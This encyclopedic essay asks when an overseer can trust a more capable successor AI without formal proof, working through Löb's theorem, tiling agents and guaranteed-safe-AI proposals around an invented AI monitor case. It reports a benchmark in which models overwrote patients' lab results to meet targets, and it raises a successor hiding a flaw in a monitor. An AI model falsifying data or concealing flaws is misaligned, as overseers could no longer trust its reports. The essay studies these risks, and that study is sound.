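# When a successor AI can be trusted on evidence rather than formal proof

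## What it means to trust a successor's reasoning

In AI safety, a successor is an AI system that an earlier system builds, trains, selects or hands its work to. The overseer, which may be a group of people or the earlier system, must decide whether to rely on the successor's conclusions. This is easy when the overseer can redo the work, but hard when the successor is the better reasoner, because the overseer then has to judge conclusions it could not have reached and arguments it may be unable to follow. Logicians, software engineers and AI researchers have proposed grounds for trusting a successor, but they disagree about whether anything short of a formal proof is enough.

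AI developers already hand part of the work of building the next system to their current models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026, but people still chose the goals and no system could yet design its own successor unaided. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

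### A conclusion that nobody can re-derive

Suppose a laboratory runs a monitor, a program that reads each action its AI agents propose and blocks the dangerous ones. The monitor is slow, so A, the AI system that maintains it, asks a stronger successor, B, for a faster one. B returns a much faster monitor and a three-thousand-page argument concluding that it blocks every action the old one blocks. A and the laboratory's staff can more or less follow any single page, but they cannot re-derive the whole argument. They have run both monitors on a million recorded actions and found no difference. But the conclusion covers every possible action, recorded or not, and if it is false, the laboratory will switch on a monitor that fails to block some action the old one would have blocked.

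The case is invented, but researchers have proposed plans that would produce many like it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which Agent N helps people establish whether Agent N+1 is safe. Agent N+1 then helps assess Agent N+2, and people delegate more at every step. The paper warns that some of the later arguments may rest on concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

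An overseer who asks whether to trust B may be asking any of three questions. Is B right that the new monitor blocks everything the old one blocks? Does B's reasoning generally lead to true conclusions? Does B share the overseer's aims, so that it would report a hole if it found one?

The answers can differ. The new monitor may be good even though page 1,200 of the argument contains a serious mistake, and a reasoner with an excellent record may be wrong this once. Sometimes an overseer can establish whether a conclusion is true without settling how good the reasoner is in general. In a project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their work was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about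 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours. Nobody needed to trust the agents' reasoning to read the score, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is most hopeful about this sort of research, which people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. B's conclusion about the monitor has no such score. A million agreeing tests are evidence for it, but it also covers cases that nobody has tested.

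People can also have good grounds for trusting a reasoner whose conclusions they cannot predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. In that example, people could not foresee the machine's moves, but they could justifiably believe it was reasoning effectively towards a win by considering how it searched through possible games. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the same problem in a technical report on self-improving agents, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015). They asked how an agent can reason reliably about later versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

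### Why good reasoning does not guarantee good aims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard argument that an overseer who has established that B reasons well cannot infer that B means well. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp moral truths and be moved by them to act well. He replies that an agent could plan impeccably and still lack whatever further faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible and doesn't estimate how often capable systems will have bad aims.

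Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They placed 12 language models in 40 simulated workplaces where honest work would miss a performance target. In one, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients to make them eligible. Rates of misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues also compared nine of the models with their predecessors and found that the rate had risen in four cases and fallen in five. Forty scenarios are too few to establish a trend, but the results undermine the assumption that a newer model behaves better because it is newer. Models often judged their own conduct unethical when the experimenters asked about it afterwards,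 so ignorance does not explain many of the violations.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden agenda would produce research with systematic errors, because people train them on human approval, which is a poor guide to correctness on tasks that people judge badly. The errors that remain after this training are the ones that reviewers tend to miss.

From here on, this section focuses on truth and reliability. B's aims still matter, because the overseer would receive the same report whether B missed a hole in the monitor or found one and concealed it. But a successor that shared all of the laboratory's aims could still be wrong about the monitor, and that problem is hard enough to consider on its own.

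### Proof, consistency and soundness

The strictest standard for B's reasoning is that it never leads to a false conclusion, and logicians have an exact version of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as axioms and rules of inference, where a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

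Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of the whole numbers, has seven axioms. It writes x′ for the number after x, so that 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0″. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. They yield a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′, with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the axiom x + 0 = x, with 0′ for x.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, by substituting line 2 into line 1.

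A program can check these lines by matching symbols, with no notion of what a number is.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose someone adds to Robinson arithmetic the axiom 0′ + 0′ = 0′, or 1 + 1 = 1. Together with line 3, this gives 0″ = 0′. By one of the original axioms, two numbers are equal if the numbers after them are equal, so 0′ = 0. But another original axiom is that 0 does not come after any number. The enlarged system therefore proves a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

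Soundness is the stronger property that everything the system proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose we replace Robinson arithmetic's axiom that 0 comes after no number with the axiom 0′ = 0, which says that 0 comes after itself. The new system is consistent, because all its axioms hold in an arithmetic whose only number is 0. But it is unsound as a theory of the ordinary numbers, because it proves that 1 equals 0. An overseer who searches B's work for contradictions and finds none therefore has some evidence that B's reasoning is consistent, but little evidence that its conclusions are true.

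### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Arithmetic can express the question of whether a formal system proves its own consistency, because we can code statements and proofs as numbers. The relation "n codes a proof of the statement coded by m" is then an arithmetical relation. Let T be a formal system, and write T ⊢ P for "T proves P". Write □P for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of P in T, and let ⊥ be a plain falsehood, such as the denial of 0 = 0. The consistency of T is then the arithmetical statement ¬□⊥, which means that T has no proof of ⊥.

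Kurt Gödel announced his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. In words, no consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In symbols:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Peano arithmetic, which is Robinson arithmetic plus the principle of mathematical induction, is more than enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P:

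If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Anyone who believes that T is sound believes □P → P for every P, since this only says that if T proves P, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P, in which case the implication adds nothing. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust. Researchers who study self-modifying agents call the corresponding difficulty for an agent and its successor the Löbian obstacle, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* notes.

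Schwarz's lecture notes, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, derive Gödel's theorem from Löb's in a few lines. Suppose that T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a falsehood. Since ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, T proves that too. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with ⊥ for P, so T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

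The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume S is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". Gödel's coding technique supplies a sentence S for which T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P). T can prove that if S is provable then so is P, that is, □S → □P. Together with the hypothesis that T proves □P → P, this gives □S → P. This is equivalent to S, so T proves S. Any proof in T can be checked within T, so T also proves □S, and from □S and □S → P it obtains P. Unlike the paradox, this argument is a valid proof, and it yields P only because T proved □P → P to begin with.

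These theorems concern only what T can derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that mathematicians may still have a conclusive argument, from outside T, that T is consistent. A consistency proof from T itself would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, the theorems mainly undermine attempts to justify a strong theory from a weaker one. If T cannot prove that T is consistent, then no theory whose theorems are all among T's can prove it either.

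The theorems also give a subtler example of a system that is consistent but unsound: Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If this system contained a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if Peano arithmetic is consistent. So the new system is consistent too, although it has a false axiom and even proves its own inconsistency. Checking it for contradictions would therefore never reveal that the axiom is false.

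### Certainty and reliability

One false theorem makes a formal system unsound, but reliability is a matter of degree. One can measure it by how often a system fails or by how probable it is that the system has no faults, and the two measures are easy to confuse. Engineers met the difference at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report that one system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was faultless, and the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so one might claim it had no design faults. A regulator could be highly confident of that claim without being certain, so Littlewood and Rushby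 give it a probability.

For a reasoner such as B, the counterpart of failures per demand is an error rate per claim, the share of its conclusions that are false. The counterpart of the doubt about the backup is an error rate per reasoner, the probability that B has any flaw that would ever lead it to a false conclusion. A reasoner can do better on one measure and worse on the other. If B errs on one claim in a thousand, independently each time, it is certainly unsound, but an overseer who relies on one of its claims runs a risk of only 0.1%. If there is instead a 1% chance that B has any flaw, the risk on one claim may be as high as 1%. But if the argument about the monitor contains a thousand claims that must all be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 63% in the first case and still at most 1% in the second.

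Neither figure automatically carries over to new work. An error rate per claim describes claims drawn at random from some population, and if the monitor problem is harder than the problems on which the overseer measured B, the true rate may be much higher. Confidence that a reasoner has no flaw depends on what counts as a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby list, among the grounds for believing software perfect, a formal proof that it meets its specification and high confidence that the specification captures what matters. If the laboratory has written down the wrong definition of "blocks", a flawless proof about the monitor will establish the wrong thing. The overseer never observes either figure directly and has only evidence about it, as someone who has tossed a coin fifty times has only evidence about how often it lands heads.

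### Five views of what could justify trust

There are five main views of what would justify the laboratory in switching on the new monitor. On the strictest view, B must supply a formal proof that a machine can check, as Amin demands of self-modifying programs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Advocates of calibrated belief want the overseer to assign B's conclusions probabilities that match how often such conclusions turn out to be true. On a third view, drawn from the theory of computation, the overseer checks B's work at random points, using a method with a small, known chance of passing a false claim. Those who look to mathematical practice would accept B's argument on the kind of grounds on which mathematicians accept proofs that few of them have read in full. Finally, some would base trust on B's track record together with a safety case, which is a structured argument,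 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

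## The case for requiring a proof

People who want a formal proof from every successor usually begin with a calculation. Suppose each step in a chain of successors has probability p of introducing a serious fault, the steps fail independently, and faults are never repaired. The chance that all n steps go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and there are 1,000 steps, this is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the chain almost certainly fails. If p is one in a million, the chance of success is about 99.9%.

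An AI system that rewrites its own code could make a billion small changes, and at one fault per million changes it would pick up about a thousand faults. To keep the total risk below 1%, the chance of a fault at each step would have to be about one in 100,000 for a thousand steps and about one in 100 billion for a billion steps. Testing cannot easily establish rates this low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, an overseer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a fault, on steps that resemble the real ones.

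Advocates of proof think ordinary careful reasoning is also inadequate. Imagine a person whose mind is a computer program and who edits it a billion times, trying to become more intelligent without changing their values. If they accept edits based on normal human judgement, some will go wrong. If they work out how much confidence each edit needs, they will give up on most of them. A correct proof avoids this problem because it covers every case at once and adds nothing to the probability of error.

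A common objection is that such proofs are impossible, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program computes, even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, answers that engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise need only one design that they know will carry at least 30 tons, not a way to predict what an arbitrary structure will bear. Yudkowsky fears that researchers will instead assemble an AI from algorithms that happen to work and believe, without knowing why, that it will be friendly. He thinks this ignorance is survivable if the researchers recognise it, but that the mistaken belief leads to catastrophe. Requiring a proof guards against that belief, since nobody can complete a proof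 merely by feeling confident.

### What a builder has to prove about its successor

Just as designers may choose designs they can analyse, each AI system could perhaps make only those changes to its successor whose effects it can verify directly. Existing software tools do this for many programs, for example by verifying that a loop will end because a counter falls on every pass. But the system that builds the first successor cannot directly analyse the thousandth, because much more capable systems will have designed it on principles that the first builder does not know. The first builder has to argue more abstractly that the thousandth successor will be safe because every system in the line approves only safe successors. That argument depends on each system's proofs being reliable.

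In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Let A be an agent that reasons in a consistent formal system T and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build B, an agent that also reasons in T and follows the same rule. Safe(b) means that action b is safe, and Does(b) means that B performs b. As before, □P means that T proves P.

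1. A can read B's rule in B's code. So T proves Does(b) → □Safe(b): if B performs b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. Before building B, A must show that B will do nothing unsafe. It needs a proof in T of Does(b) → Safe(b), for every action b that B might take.
3. The natural way to get from line 1 to line 2 is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which says that if T proves b safe, b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T already proves Safe(b).

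A can therefore approve B by this route only if it can already prove that each of B's possible actions is safe, and then A hardly needs B's judgement. If T proved the implication in line 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including switching off the laboratory's monitor.

The result is odd because A relies on T, acting whenever it finds a proof in T that an action is safe. But if A learns that B has found such a proof, it knows only that a proof exists, and in T that does not imply that the action is safe. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine knows how the assistant reasons, but it must still check each proof line by line, even though it knows in advance how the check will come out. It has the same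 trouble with its own work when there is a short proof that a proof of P exists, but the proof of P itself is astronomically long. The machine then knows that it could prove P, but cannot act on P.

So A can use a proof that B hands over despite the obstacle. If B's three-thousand-page argument about the monitor were a formal proof, A could check every line, and Löb's theorem would be irrelevant. The obstacle arises when B will act on proofs that A never sees, or when A cannot feasibly check the proofs it does see.

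### Two escapes and their costs

One way around the problem is to give the builder a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". Let T₂ add the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because the implication it needs in line 3 is one of its axioms. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axioms added to form T₁ are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁.

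The drawback is that every successor must be mathematically weaker than its builder. T₁, for example, can prove that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself cannot. An agent that starts with T₅ can therefore have a line of only five successors. This may not matter much for a project of known length. An overseer who expected a thousand successors could start at T₁₀₀₀, and even the last successor would have all of Peano arithmetic. But no agent in the line could approve a successor with reasoning as strong as its own, and the line could not continue indefinitely.

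Weaver's simplest proposal keeps T unchanged and changes the rule for acting. The agent may act if it proves Safe(b), or □Safe(b), or □□Safe(b), and so on for any number of boxes. Suppose B displays a lemma L, and A has proved that L implies that some action is safe. A can prove that this implication is provable. It can also prove that L is provable, because it has established that B works correctly. A can therefore prove that the action's safety is provable, which is enough under the new rule, so no successor has to be weaker than its builder.

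The new rule still leaves out some cases that ought to qualify. A may be able to prove only "either the action is safe or T proves that it is safe", and Weaver points out that neither half need be provable by itself, even with any number of boxes ("it is provable that") in front. Statements about every case are a worse problem. T can prove that, for each number g, it is provable that g does not code a proof of a contradiction. Either g codes no such proof, and a finite check confirms this, or it does, and T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could infer "every case holds" from "each case is provable", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The laboratory's question about the monitor has this form. A might prove that, for each possible action, there is a proof that the new monitor handles it correctly, and still be unable to prove that the new monitor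 handles all actions correctly.

Telling the agent to ignore the boxes would be a reckless way to repair this. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Deleting "it proves" from the condition turns this true theorem into the false statement "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it is inconsistent", which amounts to saying that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

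Weaver's more elaborate remedy introduces the notion of "assertible" statements, which have a perfect rational justification. His axioms let an agent move from P to "P is assertible" but not, in general, back again. The resulting system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem seemed to exclude. Weaver also shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, but the agent cannot prove that the arithmetic is sound. The designer also has to decide, from outside the system, that an agent may act on what is merely assertible, and has to give up the assumption that statements about assertibility are always either true or false.

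### The thesis advisor's theorem

Benja Fallenstein wrote *Naturalistic trust among AIs* during a MIRI workshop where participants discussed Weaver's idea. She and Yudkowsky had noticed a further gap in the simple version. Suppose a theorem prover displays a statement whenever it has proved the statement, or proved that it is provable, or proved that it is provable that it is provable, and so on, but does not display the number of levels. An agent that sees the statement knows only that it would be correct with some number of repetitions of "it is provable that" in front of it. The agent cannot act, even though the prover accepts exactly the kinds of evidence that the agent accepts. Fallenstein told a parable to explain why the agent's refusal might be right.

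Suppose a young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem, and you ask for the proof. She says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, and she has carefully established that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and never states anything unchecked. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, after the same careful checks, and the line of advisors goes back forever because history in this world has no beginning. Each mathematician seems to have a good reason to accept the theorem, and the young one insists that infinitely many people have proved it, but nobody in the line has ever worked through a proof.

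Fallenstein concludes that something has to decrease going back along the chain. You may accept a theorem because someone who reasons like you has accepted it, but only a finite number of links may separate you from someone who proved it. The strength of the theory decreases in the ladder of theories, and the number of boxes decreases in Weaver's scheme. If a prover accepts a lemma because another prover displayed it with the number 1,584, it must display the lemma with at least 1,585. Anyone who follows the numbers down will therefore reach the prover that actually proved the lemma, which isn't assured if a prover leaves out the number.

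Fallenstein argued that the parable is relevant even though the real past is probably finite, because ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds. If a formal system allowed the advisors' reasoning, someone could turn the story into a proof of a contradiction. Her example is Peano arithmetic plus the axioms "if this system proves P, then P", where "this system" includes the new axioms. By Löb's theorem, the system proves every statement.

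The parable also applies to people and AI systems that do not reason in formal logic. If each model helps vouch for the next, as in the programme Bowkis and colleagues describe, an overseer could receive a long series of sincere endorsements even though no model had examined the evidence. The overseer therefore needs to know how many endorsements separate a report from the work behind it.

It is less clear whether the obstacle survives outside formal logic. A reader of Fallenstein's post objected that a real theorem prover has some small chance of error, so an agent would have to treat its reports as only probably true, and the difficulty might vanish. Another participant conceded that it might, but expected an AI system to keep using deductive logic when reasoning about another system's source code. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with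 the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. Work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, avoids the obstacle in a similar way. Löb's theorem therefore limits overseers who accept only proof, but does not show that every overseer must do so.

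### Systems that never make a false claim

A more recent theorem seems to threaten the proof view from another side. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
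- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing. Suppose a program A checks whether programs eventually stop, and always gives some answer. Consider a program G that runs A to check whether G stops. If A outputs "it stops", G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once. An accurate A can't output "it stops", because G would then run forever. So A outputs something else, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G stops, but A has to output "don't know".

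Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that enter harmful states, which is closer to what an overseer of AI systems would want to check. They also have a version with a time limit, in which, for any number of steps N, there is a program that people who trust A can show with a short argument is still running after N steps. A must answer "don't know" unless it spends almost N steps on the program. Training a better system, A′, to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because there is a corresponding program for A′.

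I think the case for requiring a proof depends almost entirely on defining accuracy as never making a false claim, though that needs some qualification.

A person who believes only that A is right 999,999 times in a million cannot conclude that G stops, because G may be the exception. People therefore have an advantage over A only if they trust it with certainty. Both people and A can prove that if A is accurate, then G stops. People can conclude that G stops only because they also assume that A is accurate, and a second AI system that trusted A could do the same. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

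The paper also gives a version of the theorem for calibrated systems. If such a system always finishes its work, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and about which the system always abstains. This version does not restore the theorem's full force, because it requires calibration on each program separately. If the system sometimes answers "it stops", the probability of that answer must be within 0.25 of the probability that that program stops. Calibration usually concerns many claims taken together, so a forecaster who is badly wrong about G and right about a million other programs can be well calibrated in the usual sense and still fail this test.

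The theorem implies that an overseer who insists on proof, so as never to accept an unsafe successor, will sometimes have to reject a safe one. Yudkowsky's bridge builders already accept a similar tradeoff, since they turn down many sound structures that they cannot analyse.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The current form of the proof view mostly avoids Löb's theorem, because it requires a separate proof of each important claim instead of relying on the successor's reasoning in general. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) reject the idea that people must treat advanced AI as a black box. They hope researchers can work out what a trained network has learned, distil it into a formal representation, and prove things about that representation. They also want safety built into the physical, digital and social infrastructure around the AI because, they argue, its computations endanger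 people only when they lead to harmful actions.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described a general version of the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Checking the proof takes very little intelligence, even though finding it may take a lot, so an untrusted successor can be used to find it. Unless the checker has bugs, the overseer doesn't have to care how the successor thinks.

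The drawback of this arrangement is that no successor, including any that B builds, can ever act without the checker's approval. If B could act on its own proofs once A had approved it, A would again face the problem at line 3 of the derivation. To avoid that, every later system must submit its proposals to the same checker, under a specification that the overseer controls. The overseer then relies on the checker instead of trusting each successor.

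The main public programme of this kind belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed that scientific world models and mathematical proofs together might let people use powerful AI without harm. ARIA planned to invest an eight-figure sum in a new organisation that would develop AI systems specialised in this work. It later cancelled the plan, saying it expected general progress in frontier models to provide the same abilities, and chose instead to broaden the software toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In August 2026 it merged the research area into a wider one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. By then the programme had produced mainly tools and had not yet achieved its aim of a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

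The cancellation is ambiguous evidence. If ARIA is right that ordinary frontier models will soon write the proofs, the most laborious part of the approach is becoming automated, but that does not help establish whether the world model is true.

### What a proof leaves out

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made this point in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013), using the example of an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages only by factoring a large number, and cryptographers came to call such systems "provably secure".

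The theorem guarantees less than the phrase suggests. The system's security depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. The theorem also covers only an attacker who intercepts messages. An attacker who can get the owner to decrypt chosen messages can break the basic system completely. Rabin's method encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder on division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The attacker picks a random number r, squares it, and submits the remainder. The owner returns a square root s. About half the time, s leaves a different remainder on division by n than either r or −r does, and then the greatest common divisor of r − s and n is one of the secret primes. Rabin's proof is correct, and it even supplies this attack, because it shows how to use decryption to factor n. Real computers can also be attacked in ways that the mathematics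 of the cipher does not describe, such as by measuring how long a calculation takes.

A world model for AI would have to leave out far less than a model of a cipher does. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is founded partly on the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. Proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to disappoint their users less often than proofs that a cipher is secure, partly because correctness is easier to define and test. The safety of a powerful AI system is harder to define and test than either.

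Defenders of proof have a good but partial reply. A proof confines the doubt to stated assumptions, which people can examine, attack and improve, whereas an informal argument may also go wrong at any step. If a thousand successive proofs depend on one world model, the risk that the model is wrong need not multiply a thousandfold, though an error in it could undermine them all. The model also doesn't have to be exact, because engineers can allow for more than will happen, as they do when they rate a bridge for less than it can bear. A model of a robot arm can include every movement the motors might make. It is much less clear how to do this for the effects of an AI system's advice on a government or a market, where a model broad enough to include everything that might happen would probably rule out every action.

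The demand for proof is therefore more reasonable for some claims than for others. B's claim that the new monitor blocks every action the old one blocks is among the better candidates. Both monitors are programs and the claim is about their outputs, so stating it formally requires careful definitions of an action and of blocking, but no model of society. The laboratory can reasonably ask B for a formal proof of this claim, even if finding one turns out to be impractical. It cannot reasonably ask for a proof that B is safe, because nobody has yet written down what such a proof would have to prove.

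## The case for calibrated belief in a later reasoner

An overseer that cannot get a proof can still estimate how likely B is to be right. People do this with their own future judgement. Someone who plans to recheck a calculation tomorrow expects tomorrow's reasoning to be better than today's guess, without first proving that it will be sound. Advocates of calibrated belief think an AI system could treat its successor in much the same way, and have tried to work out which expectations about a later reasoner are coherent and what would make them reasonable.

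### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this attitude a precise form in "Belief and the Will" (1984). His reflection principle connects what a person believes now with what that person will believe later:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = r) = r

If you learned that tomorrow you would give the claim φ a probability of r, you should give it r today. Suppose A is halfway through B's argument about the monitor. A thinks there is a 60% chance that it will finish the argument 90% confident of the conclusion, and a 40% chance that it will finish 10% confident. A should therefore already be 58% confident, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and it can work this out without a theorem about its own soundness.

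Critics replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would cloud his judgement. Even if he is certain that he will later think it wise to steer for the rocks, this gives him no reason to think so now. In a reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) generalised his account and argued for it without Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general. That reading excludes Ulysses's case, since the Sirens' song teaches him nothing. But A can then apply the principle to B only after deciding that B's beliefs are an improvement on its own, which is most of what A wanted to know.

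### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory also fits A's kind of doubt poorly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what it follows from, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This rules out the sensible answer for anyone who has not done the calculation, which is about 10%. A's doubt about the monitor is similar. Both monitors are fixed programs, so whether they agree on every action is already settled, but A has not worked it out.

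A reasoner that assesses its later self must also have beliefs about its own beliefs, which can lead to paradox. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot contain its own definition of truth, because the language could then express a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false". *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the result step by step.

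A system can know its own probabilities to any precision as long as it does not know them exactly. If the system's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1".

Suppose the system gives G, which says that G's own probability is below 1, a probability such as 0.7. The system is then certain that this probability is below 0.8, so it is certain of G, which contradicts the assumption that G's probability is below 1. The system must therefore give G probability 1. If it knew this exactly, it would be certain that G is false, which is also a contradiction. But it knows only that its probability for G is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, and it can consistently believe all of this while also believing that the probability is slightly below 1. It is therefore wrong about its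 own probability for G, but by less than any positive amount.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but did not show how to compute one. Their result also concerns a system's beliefs about its present probabilities, but A needs to know whether later probabilities will be better.

### Belief as a market

Garrabrant and colleagues, also at MIRI, gave a method that a computer could in principle run. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50% must buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes proved statements day by day.

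A trader is a computer program that places orders based on the prices so far, to exploit mistakes in them. Its running time on day n must be at most polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is still compatible, by elementary logic, with what the prover has published. A trader exploits the market if these values have a floor but no ceiling, so that it risks a limited loss for an unlimited profit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit.

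Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 100. A trader buys one share a day. By day 99 it has spent $49.50, which is the most it could lose. From day 100 every share is worth $1, so each new purchase brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor. To become one, it would have to raise the price towards $1 quickly enough that the daily gaps between the price and $1 add up to a finite sum.

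An inductor can become confident in a claim long before it is proved. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run on successive inputs. One could prove that each output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, perhaps for centuries. An inductor learns the pattern and becomes nearly certain by day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, however long the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to begin trusting the later ones.

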